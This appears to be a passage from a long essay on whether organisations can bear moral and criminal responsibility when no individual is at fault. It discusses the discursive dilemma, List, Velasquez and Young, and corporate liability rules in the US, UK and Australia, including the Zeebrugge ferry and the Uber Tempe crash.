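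All of this takes time, so it could worsen the capacity shortage unless police forces also add staff. The software now warns judges about combinations of answers that it associates with lethal violence. The warnings could help, but Romanchuk and Bondar's account of automated checks suggests that as such signals multiply, busy reviewers tend to look at them instead of the underlying evidence. A case without a warning may then look safer than it is.

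Officers still cannot lower a score. But when they can't provide the protection a woman's risk level requires, they must tell whoever controls the staff and equipment, and record the problem in VioGén. If they do, senior officers will find it much harder to claim later that they didn't know about it.

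## Whether an organisation can do wrong when none of its members does

In 2020 a Spanish court ordered the state to compensate Stefany González Escarraman's family without deciding whether any officer had been at fault. If every officer had done all that anyone could fairly expect, could the police force still have done wrong? Collectivists hold that some organisations can be to blame even when none of their members is, while individualists hold that only people can be to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces this dispute to a deeper one about whether facts about individuals can explain everything a group does.

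The answer affects what an injured person can ask for, and from whom. One of the families in the imaginary benefits office example never left the country, but lost €300 a month for three months because the address register was out of date. They want an explanation, an apology and their money.

### How a panel can approve what its members reject

Suppose the office had asked three officials whether to roll out its matching program. Under the office's rules, they may approve it only if the data are reliable and the staff can check them.

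| | Are the data reliable? | Can staff check them? | Should the rollout go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel rejects the rollout by two to one if its members vote on it directly. If they instead vote on each condition and base the decision on those results, the panel approves the rollout, although Ben and Clara both think it should not go ahead.

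Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma, which generalises a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives a starker version, in which three judges can hold someone liable for breach of contract only if the answer to each of three questions is yes, and each judge answers no to a different question. The benefits office would face the same problem if its rules also required the data sharing to be lawful and each official doubted a different condition. All three conditions would pass by two to one, and the panel would approve a rollout that every member opposed.

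The panel could avoid this by always voting on the final question, but then it could not give coherent reasons. Its minutes would record that the data were reliable, that staff could check them, that nothing else was required, and that the panel had still voted no. More generally, List reports a proof that a democratic group deciding several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one and remain consistent. To be consistent, it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

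Dividing up work in a government office can have the same effect as voting separately on each premise of a decision, which such offices seldom do. If one team certifies the data, another certifies the staffing, and the project starts once both have signed, nobody has to judge whether it should start. HMRC came close to this in 2025, when no internal committee had to approve its rollout as a whole.

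### The argument that the group itself is responsible

List, who developed the argument with Pettit, concludes that a group organised in this way can be an agent, meaning something that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. He thinks even a thermostat could meet this low standard. He also argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which gives us some reason to think they are.

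Responsibility requires more than agency. List sets three conditions, and the benefits office arguably meets them all:

- *Moral agency.* The group can judge its choices to be right or wrong and act on those judgments. The office has lawyers, a complaints procedure and rules on fair treatment.
- *Information.* It has the facts it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to them. The office could have found out how slowly the register was updated.
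- *Free choice.* It has control over what it does. The office could have kept phoning families.

The condition on information explains how an organisation could be careless when its members are not. Suppose an analyst knows that the register runs months late, the intake manager knows that the phone calls have stopped, and the payments team knows that it stops an allowance whenever it sees a flag. Each fact seems harmless to those who know it, but someone who knew all three could predict the harm. Nobody in the office knows all three, although the office could have brought them together.

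A natural objection is that an organisation acts only through its members, so its responsibility must ultimately be theirs. List answers that a person cannot act without a visual cortex and muscles, but we attribute the action to the person. In the same way, an organisation's act depends on its members without being the act of any of them.

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French had defended corporate responsibility without relying on votes, arguing that a corporation has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which shows who may decide what, and rules that determine when a decision counts as the corporation's own. When executives decide according to those rules, the corporation acts for its own reasons, even if the executives privately had others. A payments clerk may stop a family's allowance just to clear a queue. If the office's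 procedures authorise the clerk to stop payments when a case is flagged, the office has stopped the allowance because it believed the family had moved.

French's account suits a bureaucracy better than the discursive dilemma does, because it covers ordinary decisions that nobody votes on. But it shows only whose decision it was, so a family that agreed the office had stopped the money would still have to show that the office was wrong to do so.

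List cautions that a group isn't necessarily responsible for a harm just because no individual is. If pedestrians converge unforeseeably and someone gets hurt in the crush, there may be nobody to blame, and the crowd is too loosely connected to be an agent. He contrasts this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank off Belgium in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found extremely poor safety standards throughout the company that ran it.

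A problem with the theory is that worse management can give an organisation a stronger excuse, because an office too disorganised to bring its information together may fail the conditions for responsibility. List proposes to withhold operating licences from powerful organisations that cannot show that they meet the conditions. That might work for a ferry company, but a government can hardly shut down the only office that pays child benefit. For a disorganised public body, it seems better to blame the people who set it up that way, as an individualist would.

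### The case that only people do wrong

In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*, Velasquez (1983) argues that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention to do it and carried it out with a body under their direct control. A corporation has neither a mind nor a body, so its acts begin with the people in it. He adds that we cannot punish a corporation without hurting its members, some of whom may be innocent.

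This argument is strongest for deliberate wrongdoing. If a director orders staff to deceive an auditor, saying that the organisation lied adds little. But Velasquez sets aside negligence and omissions when he summarises his argument, and nobody in the benefits office intended to harm a family that was entitled to the money. An individualist therefore needs other arguments for cases like this one.

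In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) deny that a bad outcome creates a fixed amount of blame that we must then distribute, and List largely agrees. A collectivist therefore has to identify a standard that the office itself failed to meet.

They also argue that an organisation will almost always have an excuse if its members are to blame, because it cannot refuse what they make it do. They compare the organisation to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. The comparison assumes that the members are outsiders interfering with the organisation. On List's account, the office makes decisions through people following its procedures, so their control over the office no more excuses it than dependence on a brain excuses a person.

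Bhargava and Velasquez pose a harder challenge by asking when an organisation would be excused. Suppose an agent planted inside BP by a foreign government had caused its oil spill. BP would not be to blame, but Bhargava and Velasquez think collectivist theories cannot explain why. Saying that an organisation is at fault means nothing if every harm without a guilty individual automatically counts as its fault.

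The information condition suggests that an organisation has an excuse if combining everything its members knew or could reasonably have found out would not have revealed the danger. The benefits office would be excused, for example, if the agency that runs the register had given it false update dates. It has no such excuse when the analyst, the intake manager and the payments team hold the necessary facts between them. Under this test, an office can be at fault when none of its members is, but it isn't automatically at fault.

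### Whether someone could always have objected

Another individualist reply starts from the panel's votes. Ben cannot say that his vote made no difference, because the panel found the data reliable by two to one. If he had called them unreliable, the panel would have rejected the rollout, as he wanted. The same is true of Clara's vote on whether staff could check them.

In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), Moen bases a general objection on this kind of strategic behaviour. He holds that members are responsible for what their group does because they can influence which views it forms. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), he argues that we should stop explaining events by group agency altogether, because such explanations hide the people acting strategically within the group.

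Ben's power over the result does not prove he was at fault. To use it in the vote, he would have had to lie about the data and guess how Anna and Clara would vote. It would be odd to blame an official for honestly answering the question they were asked.

But he had honest options too. He could have told the others that he opposed the rollout, asked for a vote on it, or put his objection in the minutes. Whoever wrote the voting rules could have required a final vote. In the benefits office, a payments clerk could have asked intake what a flag meant, and the intake manager could have told payments that the calls had stopped. This is the individualists' best argument, because in almost any organisation someone could have asked a question. On this view, blame only looks absent because it is spread thinly.

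The argument is weak where it moves from "could have asked" to "should have asked". Staff who questioned every approval they received would get little else done, and dividing up work is useful because people can rely on one another. A person is at fault for not asking only if they had some reason to suspect a problem or if asking was part of their job. The pilot's figures gave the people at HMRC's workshop such a reason, but the temporary staff had much less evidence of a problem.

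So applying the argument will often reveal more individual fault than an inquiry finds, but it cannot guarantee that someone is at fault in every case. List accepts that individuals may be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, for authorising it, or for designing the group's procedures. He denies only that their shares must add up to the group's responsibility.

Some evidence also counts against treating the discursive dilemma as proof of a group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish their individual reasons. In some cases a majority agrees on who should win, but no majority accepts the premises meant to justify the result. If the Court has a mind of its own, later judges should give those premises as much authority as reasons that a majority did support. If the Court's views are just those of most of its members,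 reasons with majority support should count for more.

The study finds no break between the Court's attitudes and those of its members, and concludes that the dilemma raises questions about designing institutions. Legal scholars had already reported that such cases leave confusing precedents, which we would not expect from a single rational mind. But in these cases the Court reaches the result that most of its judges prefer, so the finding is less informative about a panel whose rules force it to vote on premises and accept the conclusion that follows. The finding does show that a group can face the dilemma without forming a coherent view of its own.

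### Young's duty to repair

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people could have a duty to put an injustice right without being to blame for it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move out when a developer buys her apartment building. Sandy has a job but cannot find anywhere affordable near it. When she finally finds an apartment, the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she doesn't have. The people she deals with follow the law and treat her decently. Young thought Sandy still suffered an injustice, because the housing market as a whole leaves people like her at risk of homelessness.

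Young distinguishes liability, which applies to those who caused a past harm and were at fault, from a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process. They share a duty to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

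In the benefits office, this gives people something to do before anyone has settled who was at fault. The ministry has the most power and has gained from the savings, so it should do the most. The payments team should help too, even if its mistake was reasonable. People may also describe what went wrong more candidly if doing so does not mean admitting fault.

Young's model is less satisfactory as an answer to the injured family. She holds that victims share the responsibility for bringing about change because they have the strongest interest in it. The family may want to campaign, but they asked who owes them something. Young also didn't intend her model to replace liability where someone has committed an identifiable wrong. She meant it for processes like a housing market, which, unlike a benefits office, has no director or budget.

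In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who have a duty to act in future and do nothing eventually become guilty of neglecting it. For example, a senior Robodebt official who sincerely believed in income averaging at the start could no longer use that belief as an excuse after learning of the tribunal's rulings against it.

### Who owes the family an explanation, an apology and money

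| View | Explanation | Apology | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation can be at fault | The office | The office, through someone who can speak for it | The office, for its own wrong |
| Only people can be at fault | The people who made the decisions | Anyone among them who did wrong | Anyone among them who did wrong; the office too, if there is a reason other than blame |
| Many people are each slightly at fault | Each person, for their own part | Several people, each for a small fault | Each in proportion to their fault, which may fall far short of the loss |
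| People share a duty to repair | Everyone involved, with the most powerful taking the lead | Nobody in particular | Mainly those with the most power and benefit |

The theories differ less over the explanation than the table suggests. None of the staff could explain the whole episode from memory, because each knew only part of it. Only the office can open its files and compel all of the staff to contribute. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that we can reason with and hold to what they say. Even someone who rejects his conclusion can accept that the office should investigate and answer the family's questions.

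Compensation does not depend much on blame either. Velasquez's worry about innocent people is a serious objection to fining a public body, because taxpayers would bear the cost. It has less force against compensation. If 300 families each lost €900, repaying them all would cost €270,000, or three cents each for nine million taxpayers. If they are not repaid, each family bears a €900 loss caused by a system run for the public's benefit. That seems unfair whether or not anyone did wrong, so even an individualist can accept it as a reason for the office to pay.

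The dispute matters most for the apology. A payments clerk can regret stopping the allowance, but has nothing to confess if the mistake was reasonable. An individualist who thinks everyone was blameless must conclude that the family is owed sympathy and money but no admission of wrongdoing. A collectivist can say that the office wronged the family and that its director should admit this on its behalf.

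Whether an office can really apologise is debatable. List himself thinks that organisations have no conscious experience, which would mean that an office cannot feel remorse. If an apology requires remorse, only the director could feel it, and the director may have joined too recently to have been involved. But even without feeling anything, an office can state publicly that the family told the truth, that it should have checked, and that it will check in future. The family probably cares more about that statement than about remorse.

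### When blaming the system protects the people who run it

People harmed by automated decisions often blame the machine. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they lack intentions, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. Treating them as responsible shields the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped what the systems did.

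Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who have died allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care that doctors had approved. They say UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The company denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision.

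That defence shifts attention from the algorithm to the reviewers, who could then become the moral crumple zone. An organisation can therefore protect its managers by blaming either the machine or the person nearest to it. Both responses neglect the questions of who chose the tool, who set the reviewers' workload, and what those people knew about the tool's errors.

Killoran and Park nevertheless think that institutions should pay attention when the public blames an AI system, because the complaints can help to locate the failure. They distinguish three kinds:

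- *Ignorance.* People say that they do not understand how the system reached its result, which suggests a lack of transparency.
- *Diminished control.* People say that they could not change or override the result, which suggests that the institution gave the system too much authority.
- *Condemnation.* People say that the result was unacceptable however it came about, which suggests that the institution broke a moral or safety standard.

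This is a sensible way to sort complaints, but Killoran and Park do not test how reliably it identifies the right cause. A parent whose child benefit stopped because of an old flight record might well have said they did not understand the system. A clearer letter would have helped, but HMRC would still have suspended the payment before checking the payroll.

Blaming an organisation can shield people much as blaming a machine can. Bhargava and Velasquez warn that once we hold a corporation responsible, the individuals who acted through it may never face justice. List would reply that an organisation's fault leaves its members' own responsibility intact. That resolves the logical problem, but in practice an inquiry with limited time may stop once it has blamed "the system". If the Robodebt inquiry had stopped there, it would have missed the deceptions by Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson.

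## Convicting a company through its employees

Criminal courts in the United States and England usually look for a guilty person first and then treat that person's crime as the company's own. They therefore rarely have to decide whether an organisation can do wrong when all its members are innocent. Rules of attribution determine whose acts and states of mind count as the organisation's. The American and English rules differ over how senior the guilty person must be, but neither applies when no such person exists.

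### Respondeat superior

The American rule, respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), is the broader one. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that at least one employee met every element of the offence, including the required state of mind.

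Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) show in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* how a company can escape this rule. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company and a contractor have no conflict of interest. Employee B knows about a conflict but not about the certification. The company has made a false statement, but the offence requires that someone made it knowingly and wilfully, and neither employee did.

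The US Justice Department has made such cases even less likely to reach court. In December 2025, two senior officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. One opposed holding companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff. They allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

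### The directing mind and the Zeebrugge ferry

Under the traditional English rule, the identification doctrine, a company can be convicted only if someone near the top is guilty. The rule comes from *Tesco v Nattrass*, a House of Lords case, reported in 1972, about a Tesco shop that charged a customer more than the advertised price for washing powder. The judges held that the shop's manager was too junior for his carelessness to count as Tesco's. Only the company's "directing mind and will" could make it guilty. According to Mondaq's *Reforming corporate criminal liability*, this ordinarily means the board, senior officers, and anyone to whom the board has given full discretion to act independently.

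Later courts narrowed the group further. Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023) cites a 2018 decision that, on the facts of that case, even Barclays' chief executive and finance chief were not the bank's directing mind.

The doctrine's best-known failure followed the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that List cites as an example of organisational fault. On 6 March 1987 it left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant boatswain had been asleep, but the inquiry also criticised management and described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness", according to The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?*. A coroner's jury unanimously found that 187 of the victims had been unlawfully killed (Spooner, 1995).

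Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals with manslaughter. According to the judgment in *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*, the company argued that manslaughter could only mean one natural person killing another. The judge rejected this argument, so a company could in principle be guilty of manslaughter under English law. But in October 1990, after 27 days of trial, he told the jury that there was not enough evidence against the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant boatswain.

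Those two employees were much too junior to be the company's directing mind. English judges also refused to add several people's failings together, so proof of sloppiness throughout the company could not replace proof of one senior person's guilt. This favours large companies, because their directors are further from the work that can kill people. Parliament eventually created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior managers organise a company's activities.

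### The senior manager rule

For other crimes, Parliament still requires a guilty individual but has lowered the rank that person must hold. It made this change for economic crimes such as fraud in December 2023. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has applied the same approach to every criminal offence in the United Kingdom. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The rule does not apply to conduct that takes place entirely abroad and would not have been an offence if the organisation had done it.

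Prosecutors do not have to show that the organisation approved of the crime or knew about it, according to Mondaq. Having reasonable procedures to prevent crime is not a defence either (Hargreaves, 2026, *Section 250*). Under this rule, a well-run company can therefore be convicted because of one dishonest manager, but a badly run company can't be convicted if its managers have committed no offence. Anyone who thinks an organisation's systems can be at fault would want close to the opposite.

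The new rule would have mattered in the Barclays case, because a chief executive is plainly a senior manager. Prosecutors would still have had to prove an offence. The rule would probably not have changed the result of the Zeebrugge trial, because the evidence against the more senior defendants was too weak, and neither the chief officer nor the assistant boatswain ran a substantial part of the company.

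The rule is also unlikely to help the families whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped. It covers companies, other incorporated bodies and partnerships, and English courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown without explicit wording. Even if the rule did apply to HMRC, nobody has accused an official there of a crime.

Cronin's *Corporate Criminal Liability Discussion Paper Response* uses the example of British banks that sold many customers unsuitable payment protection insurance. Suppose a court considered this dishonest enough to be fraud. The staff who sold the insurance were honestly following company policy and common industry practice, and perhaps no director was dishonest either. Cronin argues that a court could not then convict the bank under either the English or the American rule, however much harm it had done, and wants the law to recognise fault in the company itself. A sceptic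 might reply that if everyone involved was honest, fraud is the wrong charge.

### Adding up what employees know

American courts have tried to deal with divided knowledge by adding together what a company's employees separately know. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report every cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

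The bank was guilty only if it knew about its duty to report and wilfully ignored it. The trial judge told the jury to determine what the bank knew by adding up what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company that divides up its work. Otherwise, the company could plead innocence because no single employee understood the whole.

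Besides knowledge, a conviction required the jury to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. The judge told jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law and check that they followed it.

The prosecution had evidence for both. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker trying to avoid the rules. An internal memo, a branch manual and the back of the reporting form all indicated that staff should add such transactions together. The jury nevertheless convicted only the bank and acquitted Murphy, another head teller and McDonough.

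Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends companies, think the First Circuit ultimately relied on Murphy's intent, which would make this an ordinary case of respondeat superior. That is only partly right, because the court also said the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. We don't know which basis the jury used.

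Later courts have mostly refused to go further. In 1990 a court in Pennsylvania accepted that employees' knowledge could be added together but said that specific intent could not. In civil cases in 2003 and 2010, federal appeals courts similarly declined to combine pieces of innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind. In a prosecution of the Californian utility PG&E over pipeline safety, a judge let the charges stand in 2015 although prosecutors had asked the grand jury to consider the actions of all the employees. At trial, however, the court told jurors they could find that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so.

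The courts' caution is understandable, because if innocent knowledge could add up to criminal intent, it would be easier to convict a company of a serious crime than a person. In the imaginary benefits office, the analyst, the intake manager and the payments team together knew enough to predict that families would wrongly lose their allowances. Under the doctrine, a court could find that the office knew this, but not that it meant to cheat anyone. "Flagrant organizational indifference" is a more promising basis for blame, because it concerns what the organisation did about its duties. It would fit an office that ignored repeated complaints better than one that had received no warning.

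*Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes* (Gould, 2024) describes a narrower use of the doctrine, proposed by Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey. Sarch imagines a company that sends a regulator a false report. Several employees each know a fact that would help expose it, but senior managers have deliberately kept them from sharing what they know, so nobody knows enough to be guilty. Sarch would let courts combine the employees' knowledge only where managers had interfered with the flow of information to escape liability.

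This answers the complaint that the doctrine punishes bad communication, and it would discourage managers from deliberately keeping their staff ignorant. But it doesn't cover the benefits office, where nobody divided the information to hide anything. Sarch's proposal is for cases in which someone did wrong, though perhaps not a wrong that the criminal law defines. It could also be hard to use, because prosecutors would have to prove why information wasn't passed on. The NACC had this difficulty with PwC's undelivered report on Robodebt.

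### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

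The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, and its design left the response to Vasquez. She had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

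Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars. Vasquez started her training as the second operator and became a sole operator that October. The NTSB objected that the second person had been an extra pair of eyes, whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention. A lone operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

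Other safeguards were weak too:

- *Volvo's automatic braking.* The car's manufacturer had fitted a system that brakes for pedestrians. Uber disabled it during self-driving tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Later tests suggested that it could have prevented the crash or reduced the car's speed. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem by changing its radar frequency.
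- *The software's own braking.* To avoid sudden stops caused by false alarms, Uber made the software wait one second before braking hard. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it to soften the impact.
- *Supervision of operators.* Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they nevertheless caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, of whom Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

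Uber had a technical or practical reason for each change to the cars, but each change made the company more dependent on the operator. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. The self-driving division had no safety department to consider the combined effect of the changes. Its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, was also its safety manager. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, most of them minor.

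The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so these findings don't settle anyone's guilt.

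The decision about Uber had come eight months earlier. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, who had taken the case to avoid a possible conflict of interest, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain this conclusion. In WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warns that the letter does not exonerate the company.

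Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job", to keep her eyes on the road.

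Vasquez resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but she was not simply a scapegoat. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a good question about such jobs in general, but a weaker defence of Vasquez, who would have had several seconds to respond if she had been watching. If her lawyers' account is right, however, part of the distraction came from Uber.

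The operator's guilt would have been a poor basis for convicting Uber, even under a rule as broad as respondeat superior. If she was watching television, she was breaking company rules and doing nothing for Uber's benefit. Under the English rules, she would have been far too junior for her guilt to count as the company's. The decision to use one operator per car did benefit Uber, but no prosecutor has accused the managers responsible of a crime. Polk gave no reasons and was applying Arizona's own law, so we can't tell whether the difficulty of convicting Uber through its employees influenced her decision.

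The managers were probably still careless. By February 2018 Uber had caught 18 operators using phones, despite checking only occasionally. Anyone who knew this should have expected other operators to be doing the same, and an operator working alone had no colleague to notice. Tempe is therefore a better example of the law punishing one person for a small part of what went wrong than of a failure in which no one did wrong.

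### When software replaces the employee

If Uber's car had been empty, prosecutors would not even have had Vasquez to charge. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues on Oxford Law Blogs that automation will increasingly protect companies from criminal liability. Most serious corporate offences require a guilty state of mind, and the law attributes employees' states of mind to the company. An algorithm is not an employee and has no state of mind that the law recognises. An employer can be guilty if its trader knowingly uses inside information, but if a trading algorithm uses that information, there may be nobody whose guilt the court can attribute to the company.

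Prosecutors could still charge a company if a programmer deliberately designed the algorithm to break the law. Diamantis thinks this will be uncommon. Programmers may have been careless, but many important offences require purpose or knowledge, and an algorithm that learns can cause harm that its makers did not foresee. He predicts that companies will automate before they have tested their systems properly, because mistakes by software carry less legal risk than misconduct by staff.

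That prediction may overstate how much protection companies gain. They can still face civil claims for negligence, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Diamantis offers no evidence that any company has automated a job to avoid prosecution.

For the act, Diamantis (2021) argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that an algorithm's conduct should count as the company's when the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. The law already holds companies responsible for employees on those grounds. For the state of mind, he would have courts treat a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as they would treat one whose employees behaved the same way. He rejects making algorithms legal persons, partly because an algorithm has no body to imprison and no money to pay a fine.

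The comparison between algorithms and employees is hard to apply. Suppose a bank's loan officers reject far more applicants of one race than another. A court can question them and may learn that they intended to discriminate, or that they had a legitimate business reason. If an algorithm produces the same pattern, the court cannot question it that way and would have to infer a purpose mostly from the results. The court might then convict the bank of a purpose that no one there had. American courts refused to do something close to this when prosecutors tried to combine employees' innocent knowledge to prove guilt.

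The Tempe crash raises a further difficulty because the outcome would depend on how the court described the software's behaviour. A human driver who saw a pedestrian for more than five seconds and did not brake would seem reckless, but one who noticed something at the roadside and failed to recognise it as a person might only seem careless.

Control can also be divided, as in the Lipps case, where Fargo's police benefited from a search that West Fargo's police ran with Clearview's software. Diamantis's test works best for a company that designs and runs its own algorithms, as Uber did.

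Even where software is easy to compare with an employee, the comparison may clear the organisation. If HMRC had employed clerks to check benefit claims against flight records by hand, the clerks would have suspended the same families' benefits in the honest belief that those families had left the country, and no court would have found a guilty mind among them. Treating software like employees would stop organisations from escaping liability by automating, but it would not make them liable for harm that honest employees could have caused in the same way.

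## Laws that find fault in the organisation itself

Australia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have laws under which a court can convict an organisation without first identifying a guilty employee. Most of these laws still require more individual wrongdoing than they seem to.

### Corporate culture in Australia

Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code sets out how courts attribute fault to companies. Section 12.3 covers offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has the required state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". Prosecutors can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager, much as under the traditional English rule. They can also prove that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture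 that required compliance.

Culture here means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it, and it includes unwritten rules. If the employee who broke the law reasonably expected a senior manager to approve of the conduct, that is evidence of the culture, even if the staff handbook forbids it.

Section 12.3 does not make clear whether a company can be guilty because of its culture alone. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that it can, even when no individual had the guilty state of mind. The official commentary, the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, disagrees. In its example, a construction company neglects safety rules, and a crane driver breaks those rules and kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter. But if a bad safety culture could also count as an intention to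 kill, there would be no difference between manslaughter and murder.

This objection is persuasive, and it greatly limits what the section can do. On the department's reading, the culture provisions let a court attribute even the most junior employee's guilt to the company, but they do not apply if no employee is guilty.

By the early 2020s, no court had decided a case on these provisions. The one prosecution under them that went to trial failed before it reached the jury, partly because the section does not mention dishonesty, which the offence required. In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed, as one of two options, clarifying that no individual needs to have committed the complete offence.

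### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has developed a theory called "systems intentionality" that could fill this gap. Under this theory, a company's states of mind lie in the systems it actually runs. A court would therefore interpret a system's purpose objectively from how it works in practice, without searching for a manager who had that purpose.

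The High Court of Australia came close to adopting the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College, a private college, had removed two safeguards from its enrolment system to increase its profit. Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* reports that the college claimed about A$54 million in public funding for students who were unsuitable or did not know what they had signed up for. The judges unanimously held that the college had acted unconscionably. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, they found that the college's intention could be inferred from the design of the system.

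Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, reports that two of the seven judges separately used reasoning consistent with the theory. One of them, Justice Gordon, wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Bant says that two more arguably agreed, but acknowledges that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case. The case was a civil one about consumer protection, and the court held a senior executive, Blake Wills, liable for his knowing involvement in the scheme, so it did not have to decide what happens when nobody knew. The Law Commission of England and Wales has considered both systems intentionality and the Australian culture provisions, and recommended neither as an immediate reform.

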